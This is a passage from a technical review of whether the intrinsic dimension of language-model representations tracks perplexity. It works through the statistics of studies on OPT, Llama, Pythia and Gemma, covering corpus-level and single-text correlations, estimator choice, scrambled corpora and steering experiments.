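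Their account of the lower layers is weaker still, since surprisal is a property of the output. They point out that the ID of inner layers correlates with that of the last layer at above 0.6, and that the ID of the logits correlates with entropy at 0.6. But correlation is not transitive. If *A* correlates with *B* at 0.6 and *B* with *C* at 0.6, the correlation of *A* with *C* can be anything from −0.28 to 1. The argument therefore does not explain any link measured between surprisal and ID in the early layers.

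### The same geometry with different entropies

Pedashenko and colleagues reply with constructions in which entropy changes but ID does not. The easiest to picture uses the unembedding vectors, with many tokens clustered on one side of the space and a single token on the other. ID depends only on where the states lie relative to one another, but entropy also depends on where they lie relative to these vectors.

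The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 tokens are at (1, 1) and one token is at (−1, −1). For the state (5, 5), each of the 1,000 tokens has a logit of 10 and the lone token has −10, so the prediction is split almost evenly among the 1,000 and has an entropy of about 10 bits. For the state (−5, −5), the logits change sign, the lone token gets nearly all the probability, and the entropy is below 0.001 bits. Flipping the sign of every state in a cloud around (5, 5) therefore lowers the entropy from about 10 bits to almost none, but leaves all the distances between states, and so every estimate of ID, unchanged.

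Synonyms are a less artificial case in which entropy rises without any change in the states. When the vocabulary has many near-equivalents for the next word, the model has to divide its probability among them. Replacing every token with two interchangeable copies that share its unembedding vector would add exactly one bit of entropy to each prediction.

Another of their arguments needs no special vocabulary. Multiplying every state by the same number α leaves ID unchanged, since all distances grow in proportion and the ratios that TwoNN and GRIDE use stay the same. The logits, however, are also multiplied by α (ignoring any constant that the model adds to them). Consider a choice between two tokens:

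| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.998 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.84 |
| (10, 0) | 0.99995 and 0.00005 | 0.0007 |

Scaling can thus change entropy across almost its whole range while the dimension stays fixed. It also changes the code length in rate-distortion theory. If the ten-dimensional cube becomes ten times as wide and the precision remains an eighth, storing a point takes about 63 bits instead of 30. The dimension determines how many more bits it takes to make the precision twice as fine, but the total also depends on the cube's size.

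Pedashenko and colleagues also argue from continuity. The entropy of a prediction changes smoothly as the state moves, so thickening a curve into a very thin tube barely changes the average entropy, even though it raises the dimension from 1 to that of the surrounding space. Thin tubes like this can cover a higher-dimensional shape, so if average entropy depended on dimension alone, it would have to be the same in every dimension. This is a good argument about exact dimension but a weaker one about estimates, because an estimator whose neighbourhoods are wider than the tube would still return a value close to 1.

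Dimension and code length could still be correlated in trained models. Training constrains the scale of a model's states, because multiplying them all by ten would make its predictions far too confident and raise its average surprisal. Training also shapes the unembedding vectors and the states together. According to one theory, learning to predict expands the linear dimension of representations and compresses their intrinsic dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues accept that real networks are a restricted case. They conclude that no formula can give entropy from ID in general, so any correlation is an empirical fact about particular models and texts. The two teams' measurements on single texts also disagree.

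### Measuring dimension on the predictions themselves

One could try to avoid the unembedding problem by measuring the geometry of the predictions and not of the states. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024), in *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, treat the model's probabilities for the next token at each position as a single point, so that a book becomes a long sequence of points. They measure the distance between two predictions *p* and *q* with the Fisher–Rao distance:

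$$d_{FR}(p, q) = 2 \arccos \sum_{w} \sqrt{p(w)\,q(w)}$$

Here *w* runs over the vocabulary. The square roots of a prediction's probabilities form a vector of length 1, which lies on a sphere, and the Fisher–Rao distance is twice the angle between two such vectors. It is 0 for identical predictions and π when no token has positive probability under both. The same change in probability produces a larger distance near certainty. For a prediction over two tokens, raising one probability from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a distance of 0.02, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 gives 0.20.

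The correlation dimension is ν if the share of pairs of points closer than ε grows in proportion to ε^ν. Du and Tanaka-Ishii obtained 6.42 for *Don Quixote* in English, using predictions from GPT-2 XL. Averages for collections of books ranged from 5.84 in German to 7.30 in Japanese, with English at 6.39. Shuffling the words of English books raised the average to 13, and replacing the model's parameters with random numbers raised it to 80.

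Du and Tanaka-Ishii connect their value of about 6.5 to information dimension, which equals correlation dimension under certain conditions. Doubling the resolution then distinguishes about 2^6.5, or 90, times as many contexts, so specifying the forecast takes about 6.5 more bits. Perplexity, however, depends on the bits needed to encode the token once the forecast is known. For example, if a model predicts only whether a coin will land heads, and its probability for heads varies between 0.45 and 0.55, its forecasts form a one-dimensional set and each has an entropy above 0.99 bits. If the probability varies between 0.001 and 0.01, the set is still one-dimensional, but the entropy of each forecast is at most about 0.08 bits.

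The dimension also differs from perplexity in which positions it covers. Du and Tanaka-Ishii measure it only at positions where every token has a probability below 0.5. When all positions are included, the dimension at small distances falls below 2, which they attribute to positions where a single word dominates. Such positions lower perplexity considerably, but the value of 6.5 excludes them.

Their proofs concern a different question, whether next-token predictions have the same dimension as the model's full state. They define the full state as the model's probabilities for every possible continuation. They prove that the two dimensions are equal for certain Markov processes, in which each word depends only on the one before. Words in real language also depend on earlier ones, so for books they regard the dimension measured from next-token predictions as a lower bound on the dimension of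 the full state.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii's later paper, *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025), replaces the Fisher–Rao distance with the Euclidean distance between vectors of log probabilities. Each log probability is the token's logit minus a number that is the same for all tokens at that position, so this version is close to measuring the ID of the last layer's states. Dimension and loss can change independently here because a token's log probability affects the average surprisal in proportion to how often the token occurs, whereas every token in the vocabulary counts equally in the distance. If a token occurs once in a million positions and the model lowers its probability from one in a million to one in a billion, that token's contribution to the average surprisal rises by only about 0.00001 bits, but its coordinate in the vector of natural-log probabilities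 changes by 6.9.

Dimension and code length also do not always change together in measurements. During the training of the larger Pythia models, a family released with many intermediate versions, the correlation dimension fell, rose and then gradually fell again, while perplexity kept decreasing. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also had GPT-4o write deliberately bad answers to twenty general questions and compared them with normal answers, using Falcon3-10B to measure correlation dimension and perplexity.

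| Answers | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |

Repetitive and bland answers have a lower dimension and a lower perplexity than normal ones, as expected if the two were positively related. Incoherent answers also have a lower dimension, but their perplexity is higher. With only twenty questions, the exact values are unreliable, but this reversal would be impossible if the dimension of a model's predictions rose and fell with its perplexity.

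The proved link is therefore between information dimension and the number of bits needed to store continuous vectors. Entropy rises with dimension in the toy model, but nobody has shown that the model's assumptions about how predictions are spread hold for real logits. The relationship between the ID of a language model's representations and its perplexity is only empirical. No theorem determines even whether it is positive or negative, so a correlation found across corpora may not hold across single texts or across models.

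## Do corpora that a model predicts well have lower-dimensional representations?

Corpora that a model predicts well do tend to have lower-dimensional representations in Meta's OPT models, the only family on which anyone seems to have tested this, but the tendency is moderate. In the 2023 study that proposed the link, Cheng and colleagues ran 28 corpora through three sizes of OPT and compared the corpora's rankings by perplexity and by corpus-level ID.

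### The corpora and the measurements

Eleven of the 28 collections come from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language-understanding tests that consist largely of single sentences, questions and short passages. Nine are ordinary corpora: film reviews, *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989, books, French Wikipedia, tweets, CNN news, web pages, Java code, and a sample of the Pile, a large and varied collection for training language models. The remaining eight are two corpora and three scrambled versions of each. The two corpora are WikiText, a cleaned selection of English Wikipedia articles, and about 24 million tokens of text that OPT generated. Each model generated its own text, so that corpus and its three scrambled versions differ from model to model.

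Cheng and colleagues scrambled a corpus by shuffling the tokens within each text, consistently swapping each token in the vocabulary for a different one, or replacing each token with a random one.

Many items in the language tests pair two texts, such as two questions that may or may not mean the same thing. Cheng and colleagues entered each text separately. Two paraphrases are presumably close together in the model's space, but the estimators assume that points are independent.

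For each collection, they estimated the ID of the last-token representations at every layer using ESS, the estimator that uses angles between neighbours, and kept the highest value across layers. They computed the perplexity of each text and averaged it over the collection.

Averaging perplexities gives extra weight to the texts that the model predicts badly. Two texts at 4 and 8 bits per token have perplexities of 16 and 256, which average 136. Their average surprisal is 6 bits, which corresponds to a perplexity of 64. Two corpora with the same code length per token can therefore rank differently.

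### How strong the correlation is

Corpora that a model predicts badly tend to have higher-dimensional representations. The rank correlation (ρ) between perplexity and intrinsic dimension was 0.66 for OPT-350m (the smallest model), 0.49 for OPT-1.3b and 0.51 for OPT-6.7b. All three correlations are statistically significant (p-values of about 0.01 or lower).

The abstract describes the two kinds of compression as "highly correlated", which somewhat overstates the result. With a ρ of 0.51, the corpus with the higher perplexity in a randomly chosen pair also has the higher ID roughly two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. With a ρ of 0.66, it does so about three times in four.

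The correlation of 0.51 is also imprecise, since it comes from only 28 corpora. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.75, and even that assumes the corpora are unrelated, when six of them are scrambled copies of two others.

Cheng and colleagues think the link weakens as models grow because larger models find better representations and reach a minimum ID, so easy and hard corpora differ less. The ESS results give this little support. The middle-sized model has the lowest correlation of the three, and the larger models have slightly higher IDs than the smaller ones, when this explanation would predict lower IDs.

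### What the scrambled corpora contribute

In WikiText, every form of scrambling raised both perplexity and ID. Six scrambled corpora among 28 are enough to produce a sizeable correlation by themselves. Suppose that these six have the six highest perplexities and the six highest IDs, and that perplexity and ID are unrelated within the six and within the other 22. The average rank is then 25.5 for the scrambled corpora and 11.5 for the rest, compared with 14.5 overall, so the two groups lie 11 and 3 places from the middle. The correlation is

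$$\rho = \frac{6 \cdot 11^2 + 22 \cdot 3^2}{1827} \approx 0.51$$

where 1,827 is the sum of the squared deviations of the ranks 1 to 28 from their average. This happens to be the value for OPT-6.7b, and in the imaginary data it reflects only that gibberish scores high on both measures.

The real data are less extreme. Putting WikiText's tokens in random order raised its ID only slightly, so the scrambled version is probably not among the six highest. A relationship may well exist among the 22 unscrambled corpora too, but Cheng and colleagues do not report the correlation for them alone, so its size is unknown.

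The scrambled text is the only part of the study that works like an experiment, because scrambling changes a corpus's structure but not the number or length of its texts. If perplexity and ID both rise, differences in topic or source can't be responsible, so this is evidence that destroying linguistic structure raises both quantities in OPT. The scrambled corpora provide little evidence about whether news has a lower ID than tweets because the model predicts it better.

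### Other estimators and other summaries of the layers

In their appendix, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with eight more estimators and seven more ways of summarizing the layers in one number. Six of the eight summaries describe the level of ID: its maximum, minimum, mean and median, and its values in the first and last layers. Whenever one of these six correlated significantly with perplexity, the correlation was positive, for every estimator and all three models. If ID and perplexity were unrelated, some of the significant correlations would probably be negative. The consistency is only partly reassuring, because the estimators give somewhat similar results and were all applied to the same texts.

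Which correlations were significant depended heavily on the model. In OPT-350m, nearly every summary correlated significantly with perplexity under five estimators, including ESS and TwoNN. Fewer correlations were significant in the larger models. Viswanathan and colleagues, who compare the 2023 results with their own, list a correlation of 0.13 for TwoNN in OPT-6.7b, with a p-value of 0.5, whereas ESS gives 0.51 for the same corpora and model. This pattern is better evidence than the three ESS figures that the link weakens with model size, but it also means that the result in the largest model depends on the choice of ESS.

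The difference may be partly due to the paired sentences. If a text's nearest neighbour is its own paraphrase, the ratio of distances that TwoNN uses is large, and the estimated ID drops. Discarding the largest tenth of the ratios doesn't prevent this if most texts in a collection have such a partner. ESS uses ten neighbours, so one close partner affects it less. However, this could only affect the collections of sentence pairs, and in the biggest of those, most texts in a random sample of 50,000 would be without their partners.

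The remaining two summaries describe how ID varies over the layers. The change in ID, its value in the last layer minus its value in the first, correlated negatively with perplexity wherever the correlation was significant. This means that ID rises less (or falls more) between the first layer and the last when the text is harder to predict. Cheng and colleagues interpret the correlation in the opposite way, as the model projecting harder input into a higher-dimensional space before predicting the next token. The range, the maximum ID minus the minimum, correlated positively with perplexity, which they attribute partly to the correlations of the maximum and the minimum themselves.

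### Vocabulary predicts ID about as well as perplexity does

Cheng and colleagues also tried to predict ID from simple counts that don't require a language model. These are the results for OPT-6.7b, with perplexity for comparison.

| Property of the corpus | Correlation with ID (ρ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Vocabulary size | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Vocabulary entropy | 0.44 | 0.02 |
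| Average text length | 0.15 | not significant |
| Total number of tokens | 0.15 | not significant |

Vocabulary size is the number of distinct tokens in the corpus. Vocabulary entropy is higher when the corpus has more distinct tokens and their frequencies are more even. Cheng and colleagues find these correlations intuitive, since a larger vocabulary means more information to encode.

Vocabulary does not explain the whole result. If varied corpora were higher-dimensional simply because they were harder to predict, vocabulary size should rise with perplexity, but the two were not positively correlated. Long encyclopedia articles use many different words but give a model plenty of context for predicting each one, while a tweet made of common words gives it very little.

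The partial correlation makes the argument exact. It estimates how strongly *x* and *y* would correlate among corpora with the same value of *z*:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If vocabulary size and perplexity are uncorrelated, the partial correlation between ID and perplexity, controlling for vocabulary size, is 0.51/√0.75, or about 0.59, which is higher than the raw correlation of 0.51. If vocabulary size and perplexity are negatively correlated, the partial correlation is higher still. Cheng and colleagues are therefore right that vocabulary size does not account for the link between ID and perplexity.

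ID is a poor substitute for perplexity, though. Squaring the correlations shows that perplexity and vocabulary size each account for about a quarter of the variance in the ID ranking. A corpus with a high ID may be hard for the model to predict, or it may just contain many different words, and we can't tell which from the ID alone.

The direction of the vocabulary effect also depends on the estimator. With PCA and Fisher Separability, corpora with larger vocabularies generally had lower dimensions. The vocabulary count covers every token in a corpus, whereas the ID in this study comes only from last tokens. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) found that the variety of last tokens can by itself shift the estimate.

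### Does ID predict the results of fine-tuning?

Cheng and colleagues then asked whether a corpus's ID indicates how easily a model will adapt to it. They continued next-token training separately on each of 16 corpora, leaving out the language tests and the unscrambled OPT text. They trained all the parameters of OPT-350m. For the two larger models they used LoRA, which reduces computation by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones.

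Training stopped after 15 passes through the data, or earlier if the loss on held-out text had not fallen at three checks 500 steps apart. They tried three learning rates, ran each with three random seeds, and kept the rate that gave the lowest final perplexity.

They used two measures of success. The first is the final perplexity on held-out text. The second, which they call sample complexity, is the average perplexity over the *T* checks made during training:

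$$S = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{PPL}_t$$

It is low if perplexity is low from the beginning or falls quickly. ID before fine-tuning predicted both measures in all three models.

| Model | ID and initial perplexity (28 corpora) | ID and sample complexity (16 corpora) | ID and final perplexity (16 corpora) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| OPT-1.3b | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
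| OPT-6.7b | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These correlations are high, but neither measure shows how much a model has learned. Suppose that perplexity on one corpus starts at 200 and is 80, 50 and 40 at three checks, while on another it starts at 20 and is 19, 18 and 18. Sample complexity is about 57 for the first corpus and 18 for the second. By both measures the model adapted more easily to the second corpus, although perplexity fell by only a tenth there and by four fifths on the first. Both measures therefore largely reflect whether a corpus that was hard at the start is still hard at the end.

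The scrambled corpora also matter more here, because they make up six of 16 collections rather than six of 28. If they again take the six highest places in both rankings and the rankings are otherwise unrelated, the correlation is 0.71. Some of them are certain to stay near the top in perplexity, since no amount of training lets a model predict random tokens.

The obvious baseline is initial perplexity. It takes less computation than ID and should predict later perplexity on the same corpus rather well. Cheng and colleagues calculated this correlation but show it only in the appendix's charts. They neither give a number in the text nor say whether ID does better, and they do not test whether ID improves the prediction once initial perplexity is known.

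The reported correlations also don't settle whether ID is a useful predictor of fine-tuning or an indirect measure of initial perplexity. For OPT-6.7b, ID and final perplexity correlate at 0.73. If initial and final perplexity correlate at 0.9, which is only a guess, the partial correlation between ID and final perplexity depends heavily on how closely ID tracks initial perplexity. It is 0.72 if those two correlate at 0.51, so ID adds a great deal, but 0.04 if they correlate at 0.8, so ID adds nothing useful. The 0.51 comes from all 28 corpora, and the correlation could easily be higher among the 16 used for fine-tuning, which include a larger share of scrambled text.

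Perplexity does predict performance in prompting, a related setting. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) compares prompts for the same task and finds that, on most of the tasks, OPT-175B and Bloom did better with prompts of lower perplexity. Prompting involves no training, so the result is only weak evidence about fine-tuning, but it makes perplexity a baseline that any geometric measure should have to outperform.

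Prasad and colleagues made such a comparison for the other kind of intrinsic dimension, the number of trainable parameters that a task requires. Across 14 styles of written reasoning, they correlated parameter dimension and perplexity with the accuracy that Gemma-3 4B reached after training on each style. Lower values of both went with higher accuracy, with a correlation strength of 0.93 for parameter dimension and 0.82 for perplexity. Cheng and colleagues hypothesise that the dimension of a corpus's representations limits the parameter dimension, and vice versa, but they measured only representations. If they are right, the correlation between parameter dimension and accuracy is some reason to expect representation dimension to correlate with accuracy too.

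They also proposed studying how fine-tuning changes the dimension of the representations. *Less is More* studies this using local ID, which describes the neighbourhood of each point separately. Drops in average local ID tended to accompany and predict later gains in performance. Practitioners could therefore monitor the average during training, but the result doesn't show that corpora with a lower ID at the start are easier to learn.

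### Wider and newer models

The 2023 study's finding that ID grows much more slowly than model width has held up well in newer models. From OPT-350m to OPT-6.7b, the number of coordinates in each representation rose from 1,024 to 2,048 to 4,096, while ID stayed on the order of ten. Its maximum over the layers was below 100, apart from a few outliers. For individual corpora, the larger models had only slightly higher IDs, and the curves of ID across layers had similar shapes at all three sizes.

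*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports IDs between 5 and 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates, on artificial and real-world datasets. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) applies TwoNN to last-token representations from several newer models, using five separate samples of 10,000 sequences. It also finds IDs orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates, which is above 3,500 for every model.

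Cheng and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes, trained on the same data for the same objective, independently recover the dimension of the data itself. But the estimates may also be similar because the estimators are biased. Neighbour-based estimators tend to underestimate dimensions above about ten, and the study used no more than 50,000 texts per corpus. If the true ID were 30 in the smallest model and 60 in the largest, the estimates could still be close together. It is safer to conclude that ID is far below the number of coordinates than that it is the same in every model. A low ID for all corpora also does not imply that the best-predicted corpora have the lowest.

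Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with a newer family of models. The three models in the 2023 study share an architecture, a developer and their training data, so they provide much weaker evidence than three independent tests would. Cheng and colleagues say they did not examine very large models, models trained on something other than next-token prediction, or the effects of instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests).

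*Exploring geometric compression across languages in multilingual language models* is the closest thing to a replication. It compares the ID of different languages in multilingual models, including XLM-RoBERTa and Mistral. Languages in the same family had similar IDs, and a model's performance on a language correlated with the height of the first ID peak, which links geometry to performance in models other than OPT. But languages also differ in grammar, writing system and amount of training data, and any of these could affect both the peak and performance.

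*Tracing the complexity profiles* makes much narrower comparisons, between sets of sentences that differ in construction. Average surprisal was higher for sentences with subordinate clauses than for those with coordinated ones, and higher for clauses embedded in the middle of a sentence than for clauses added at the end. It was also higher when a clause could attach to either of two nouns than when only one reading was possible. Measuring ID on the same sentences can show whether it changes with surprisal for a given construction, with fewer differences in topic and source to confound the comparison. However, three contrasts can't replace a ranking of 28 corpora. The 2023 study's datasets and code are freely available, so repeating the original test on a current open model would take little effort.

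## Does the link hold for single texts?

Two teams have compared the prompt-level ID of individual texts with how well a model predicts them, and their findings disagree. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) reported that texts with a higher average surprisal have a higher ID. The revised version (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the finding with four models and three estimators. Pedashenko and colleagues found almost no relationship in a much larger collection once they took text length into account. Both samples are far larger than the 28 corpora of the 2023 study, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the disagreement.

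### Prompts of equal length

Viswanathan and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT-6.7b on texts from a small sample of the Pile, which draws on 22 kinds of source. They kept the 2,244 texts that had at least 1,024 tokens under every model's tokenizer and used the first 1,024 tokens of each as a prompt. At each layer, they correlated the logarithm of the prompts' ID with their average surprisal.

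The correlation was positive in all four models from the early layers on, with p-values below 0.01 throughout. The team plots the coefficients as curves over the layers and gives numbers for only a few. At the last layer, the correlation was above 0.5 in Llama, Pythia and OPT. The team also reports rank correlations for OPT of 0.69 using TwoNN and 0.73 using GRIDE at *k* = 4. These two values come from a plot that covers every layer, so they may be the highest values rather than typical ones.

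With 2,244 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.69 is about 0.67 to 0.71. Across whole corpora, TwoNN gave a correlation of only 0.13 for the same model, so the link looks much stronger within this set of prompts.

The choice of estimator made little difference to the direction of the correlation. In Llama, ESS, TLE and GRIDE at three neighbourhood scales all gave positive correlations, although GRIDE's were weakest at the smallest scale. Viswanathan and colleagues also tested the assumption of uniform density on six prompts. On average, the density around a token was roughly constant out to about its 20th neighbour, and GRIDE used neighbours only up to the eighth here.

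A further test makes the result in the earlier layers harder to interpret. The tuned lens trains a simple map for each layer that predicts the model's final output from that layer's representations. The entropy of this prediction measures how uncertain the model still is at that layer. If ID reflected that uncertainty, the two should correlate positively at every layer. The correlation was above 0.5 from the early layers on in three GPT-2 models, and it was positive from the middle layers on in four sizes of Pythia. In Llama and OPT it was not positive until the late layers, and in Llama it was about −0.5 around layer 20. In Llama, prompts with a high ID around that layer therefore tend to have a high final surprisal but a low entropy at the layer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain this.

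They also trained a linear classifier on each prompt's IDs across Llama's layers, which distinguished malicious prompts from benign ones with 90 to 94% accuracy on three datasets. Entropies from the tuned lens gave slightly higher accuracy on two of the datasets and much lower accuracy on the third (65% against 92%), but they did better than IDs on shorter prompts from the third dataset.

Another experiment removes differences in topic and source by altering texts. The team replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in WikiText passages with random ones. ID averaged over Llama's layers rose with each increase in the share of random words. The rise was already clear at 10%, and in most layers it levelled off once about half the words were random. The team did not report surprisal for these passages, but random words certainly raise it. Random words also add new vocabulary and break up repetitions,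 so the experiment can't show which of these changes raised the ID.

### A larger and more mixed collection

Pedashenko and colleagues used a dataset built for training detectors of machine-written text. It contains news, encyclopedia articles, essays, reviews, scientific abstracts and forum posts, written by people or by models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT, T5 and other families. After filtering, they had 172,750 texts of at least 150 tokens. They estimated intrinsic dimension with PHDim on the top layer.

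PHDim correlated significantly with cross-entropy loss, but the correlation became weak when the researchers divided the loss by the number of tokens in the text. They describe ID and entropy as "essentially uncorrelated" after controlling for length, though some dependence remained among texts with a very low ID. They show both correlations as scatter plots and give no coefficients in the paper's text.

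This division is the only control for length that they describe. Its effect depends on whether the loss was originally a total or an average, which they don't specify in the caption.

| Text | Tokens | Total surprisal (bits) | Divided by length once | Divided by length twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | 800 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Long | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.004 |

If the loss was a total, which is the natural reading, dividing it once gives average surprisal, the quantity Viswanathan and colleagues used, and the two findings conflict directly. If the loss was already an average, as it is by default in most training software, dividing it again gives a number that mostly reflects how short the text is. The first scatter plot would then agree with Viswanathan and colleagues, and the weak correlation in the second would provide little evidence about predictability.

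Even on the natural reading, dividing by length does not hold length constant. Average surprisal tends to fall over the course of a text because the model has more context to work with. ID would have to rise with length in this collection, or it would hardly have correlated with the total and not with the average. These opposite trends can hide a positive relationship. Suppose that ID and average surprisal correlate at only 0.1, ID and length at 0.4, and average surprisal and length at −0.4. The partial correlation between ID and surprisal at a fixed length is then

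$$\frac{0.1 - (0.4)(-0.4)}{\sqrt{(1-0.4^2)(1-0.4^2)}} \approx 0.31$$

The three inputs are invented, but the calculation shows why one would want to compute a partial correlation, or cut the texts to equal length, before concluding that two quantities are unrelated.

### Repetition, vocabulary and genre

The same study gives a much fuller picture of which texts have a high ID. One comparison is with gzip. PHDim had a correlation above 0.3 with the gzip compression ratio *C*, and nearly all texts satisfied

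$$10\,C \lesssim \text{ID} \lesssim 25\,C$$

The numbers make sense only if *C* is compressed size divided by original size, so text that gzip compresses badly tends to have a higher ID. These limits are loose, because ID can be anywhere from 5 to 12.5 at a ratio of 0.5, and Pedashenko and colleagues found that nearly all well-formed texts lie between about 5 and 15. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance. Length may also affect this result, because gzip compresses short texts less well than long ones.

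Counts of repeated and varied words predict ID better. The study used a program to compute dozens of such counts, and these are some of the strongest correlations with PHDim.

| Property of the text | Gemma | Qwen | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of function words | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Variety of all words | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Variety of two-word sequences | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Content words shared by adjacent sentences | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.60 |
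| Content words that recur in the text | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.61 |

Measures of syntactic variety mostly correlated weakly with PHDim, and the sign of the correlation differed between sources. The correlations were high only for texts from certain older models, such as Flan-T5, which Pedashenko and colleagues attributed to badly formed output. A linear model that combined two measures of lexical diversity with several internal features of Gemma predicted the PHDim of new human-written texts with a correlation of 0.68. The two diversity measures were its most important inputs.

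Repetition may lower ID because two occurrences of the same word have similar representations. The study found that tokens are closer to their nearest neighbour, on average, when that neighbour is another copy of the same token. A word that occurs exactly twice can therefore lower a TwoNN estimate in the same way as a pair of paraphrases in a corpus.

The team also damaged the spelling of texts to see what ID responds to. The table gives the median PHDim.

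| Change to the text | Gemma | Qwen | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.69 | 8.11 | 9.11 |
| A fifth of letters swapped for look-alike characters, at random | 9.47 | 9.83 | 7.91 |
| The same, but identical words stay identical | 8.90 | 8.87 | 6.54 |
| Inner letters of each word scrambled, identical words stay identical | 11.17 | 10.25 | 9.14 |

Pedashenko and colleagues conclude that ID is robust to changes that destroy meaning but keep the pattern of repetition. The third row supports this conclusion for Gemma. The fourth does not, because scrambling the inner letters raised ID by about 2.5 even though it also keeps the pattern of repetition. The look-alike characters in the third row should make many words far harder to predict, at least when they first occur, but ID in Gemma barely rose. This counts against a tight link between ID and surprisal, although the team did not measure surprisal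 here.

Genre follows a similar pattern. Scientific and medical texts had the lowest mean PHDim, about 8, followed by encyclopedic text and news at about 9. Opinion, forum posts and fiction reached about 10.5, and short stories had the highest mean. The order of the sources was almost the same for all three models. This fits the correlations with repetition, since scientific prose repeats the same terms and a story is likely to use more varied words.

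The researchers also analysed 189 texts that each exist in an elementary, an intermediate and an advanced version. Mean PHDim rose from 9.5 for the elementary versions to 12.5 for the advanced ones. This difference is at least as large as the gap between scientific writing and fiction, although the researchers regard genre as the stronger influence. The three versions have much the same content, so wording alone can shift ID as much as genre does.

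### What steering shows about causes

Pedashenko and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what in a text raises its ID. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few directions from a long list, here about 16,000 per layer of Gemma-2-2B. These directions are called features, and many of them respond to a recognisable theme or style. The team measured how active each feature was in each text and selected features that correlated with ID. Features active in scientific texts correlated negatively with ID (about −0.3 to −0.43), while those active in stories and informal writing correlated positively (0.33 to 0.4).

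They then steered the model, which means strengthening one feature while it writes. At each step they replaced the representation **x** with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \lambda A\,\mathbf{d}$$

where **d** is the feature's direction, *A* is the highest activation seen for that feature in other texts, and λ sets the strength. They tried values of λ from 0.25 to 15 and reported the largest that left the text coherent. In one example, the unsteered model wrote about a fuel problem in an old Ford. Strengthening a feature with a positive correlation turned this into a story about a mechanic named John who could not get the car to start. With a feature that had a negative correlation, the passage began to describe itself as a research paper.

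This is good evidence that the features control style. The abstract also presents the features' effects on ID as causal, which requires comparing the measured ID of steered and unsteered texts. The 2025 version instead gives sample passages and describes their style. In the 2026 version, Pedashenko and colleagues add what they describe as a small-scale test of causality, using 40 texts.

A measured change in ID would not show what caused it. The passage in the style of a research paper also repeats itself, and repetition alone could lower its ID. To separate the effect of repetition from that of formal tone, researchers would need steered texts with the same lexical diversity as the unsteered ones. They could also steer in random directions with the same strength to test whether any disturbance of the model has a similar effect. None of this would establish a link between ID and surprisal,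 which the steering experiment does not address.

### Memorised texts

Memorisation provides an indirect test, because a model finds text it has memorised highly predictable. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, sampled 150-token sequences from the Pile and gave the beginning of each to four GPT-Neo models with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, always choosing its most probable token, reproduced the rest word for word. Arnold estimated ID by applying TwoNN to the representations of a different model, BERT.

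Models of every size memorised low-ID sequences more often than high-ID ones when the sequences occurred fewer than ten times in the training data. For sequences that occurred 10 to 100 times, this effect was weaker in large models and slightly reversed in small ones. ID hardly mattered for sequences that occurred more than 100 times.

When a model reproduces a passage in this way, each token is the model's most likely prediction, so the passage's surprisal is usually low. The result for rare sequences therefore agrees with Viswanathan and colleagues, but it may have a simpler explanation. Arnold's low-ID example (2.08) is a website's privacy notice, and the high-ID example (9.07) is a travel guide's description of a lakeside town. Privacy notices closely resemble one another, and Arnold counted only exact duplicates. A model may have been trained on many slightly different versions of a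 supposedly rare notice, or it may be able to complete the notice without having been trained on it.

The same thing could contribute to the correlation in Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, the source of the 2,244 prompts. Standard legal and technical wording would have both low ID and low surprisal.

### Why the two studies might disagree

Length cannot explain the positive correlation, since all of Viswanathan and colleagues' prompts had 1,024 tokens. The choice of layer doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Pedashenko and colleagues used the top layer, where Viswanathan and colleagues found correlations above 0.5 in three models. Model size is also an unlikely explanation. Gemma-2-2B is smaller than the four main models in Viswanathan and colleagues' study, but in the tuned-lens test, ID correlated with entropy in the late layers of GPT-2 and of Pythia models with as few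 as 160 million parameters.

The difference in estimators is harder to rule out. PHDim was the only estimator that Pedashenko and colleagues compared with cross-entropy, and Viswanathan and colleagues did not use it. The two studies can be connected through TLE, which correlated with surprisal in Llama and had a correlation of at least 0.67 with PHDim on the same model's representations. If, for example, TLE correlates with surprisal at 0.6 and with PHDim at 0.67, the correlation between PHDim and surprisal can be anything from about −0.19 to nearly 1. It could be zero, but only if PHDim correlates just with the part of TLE that is unrelated to surprisal.

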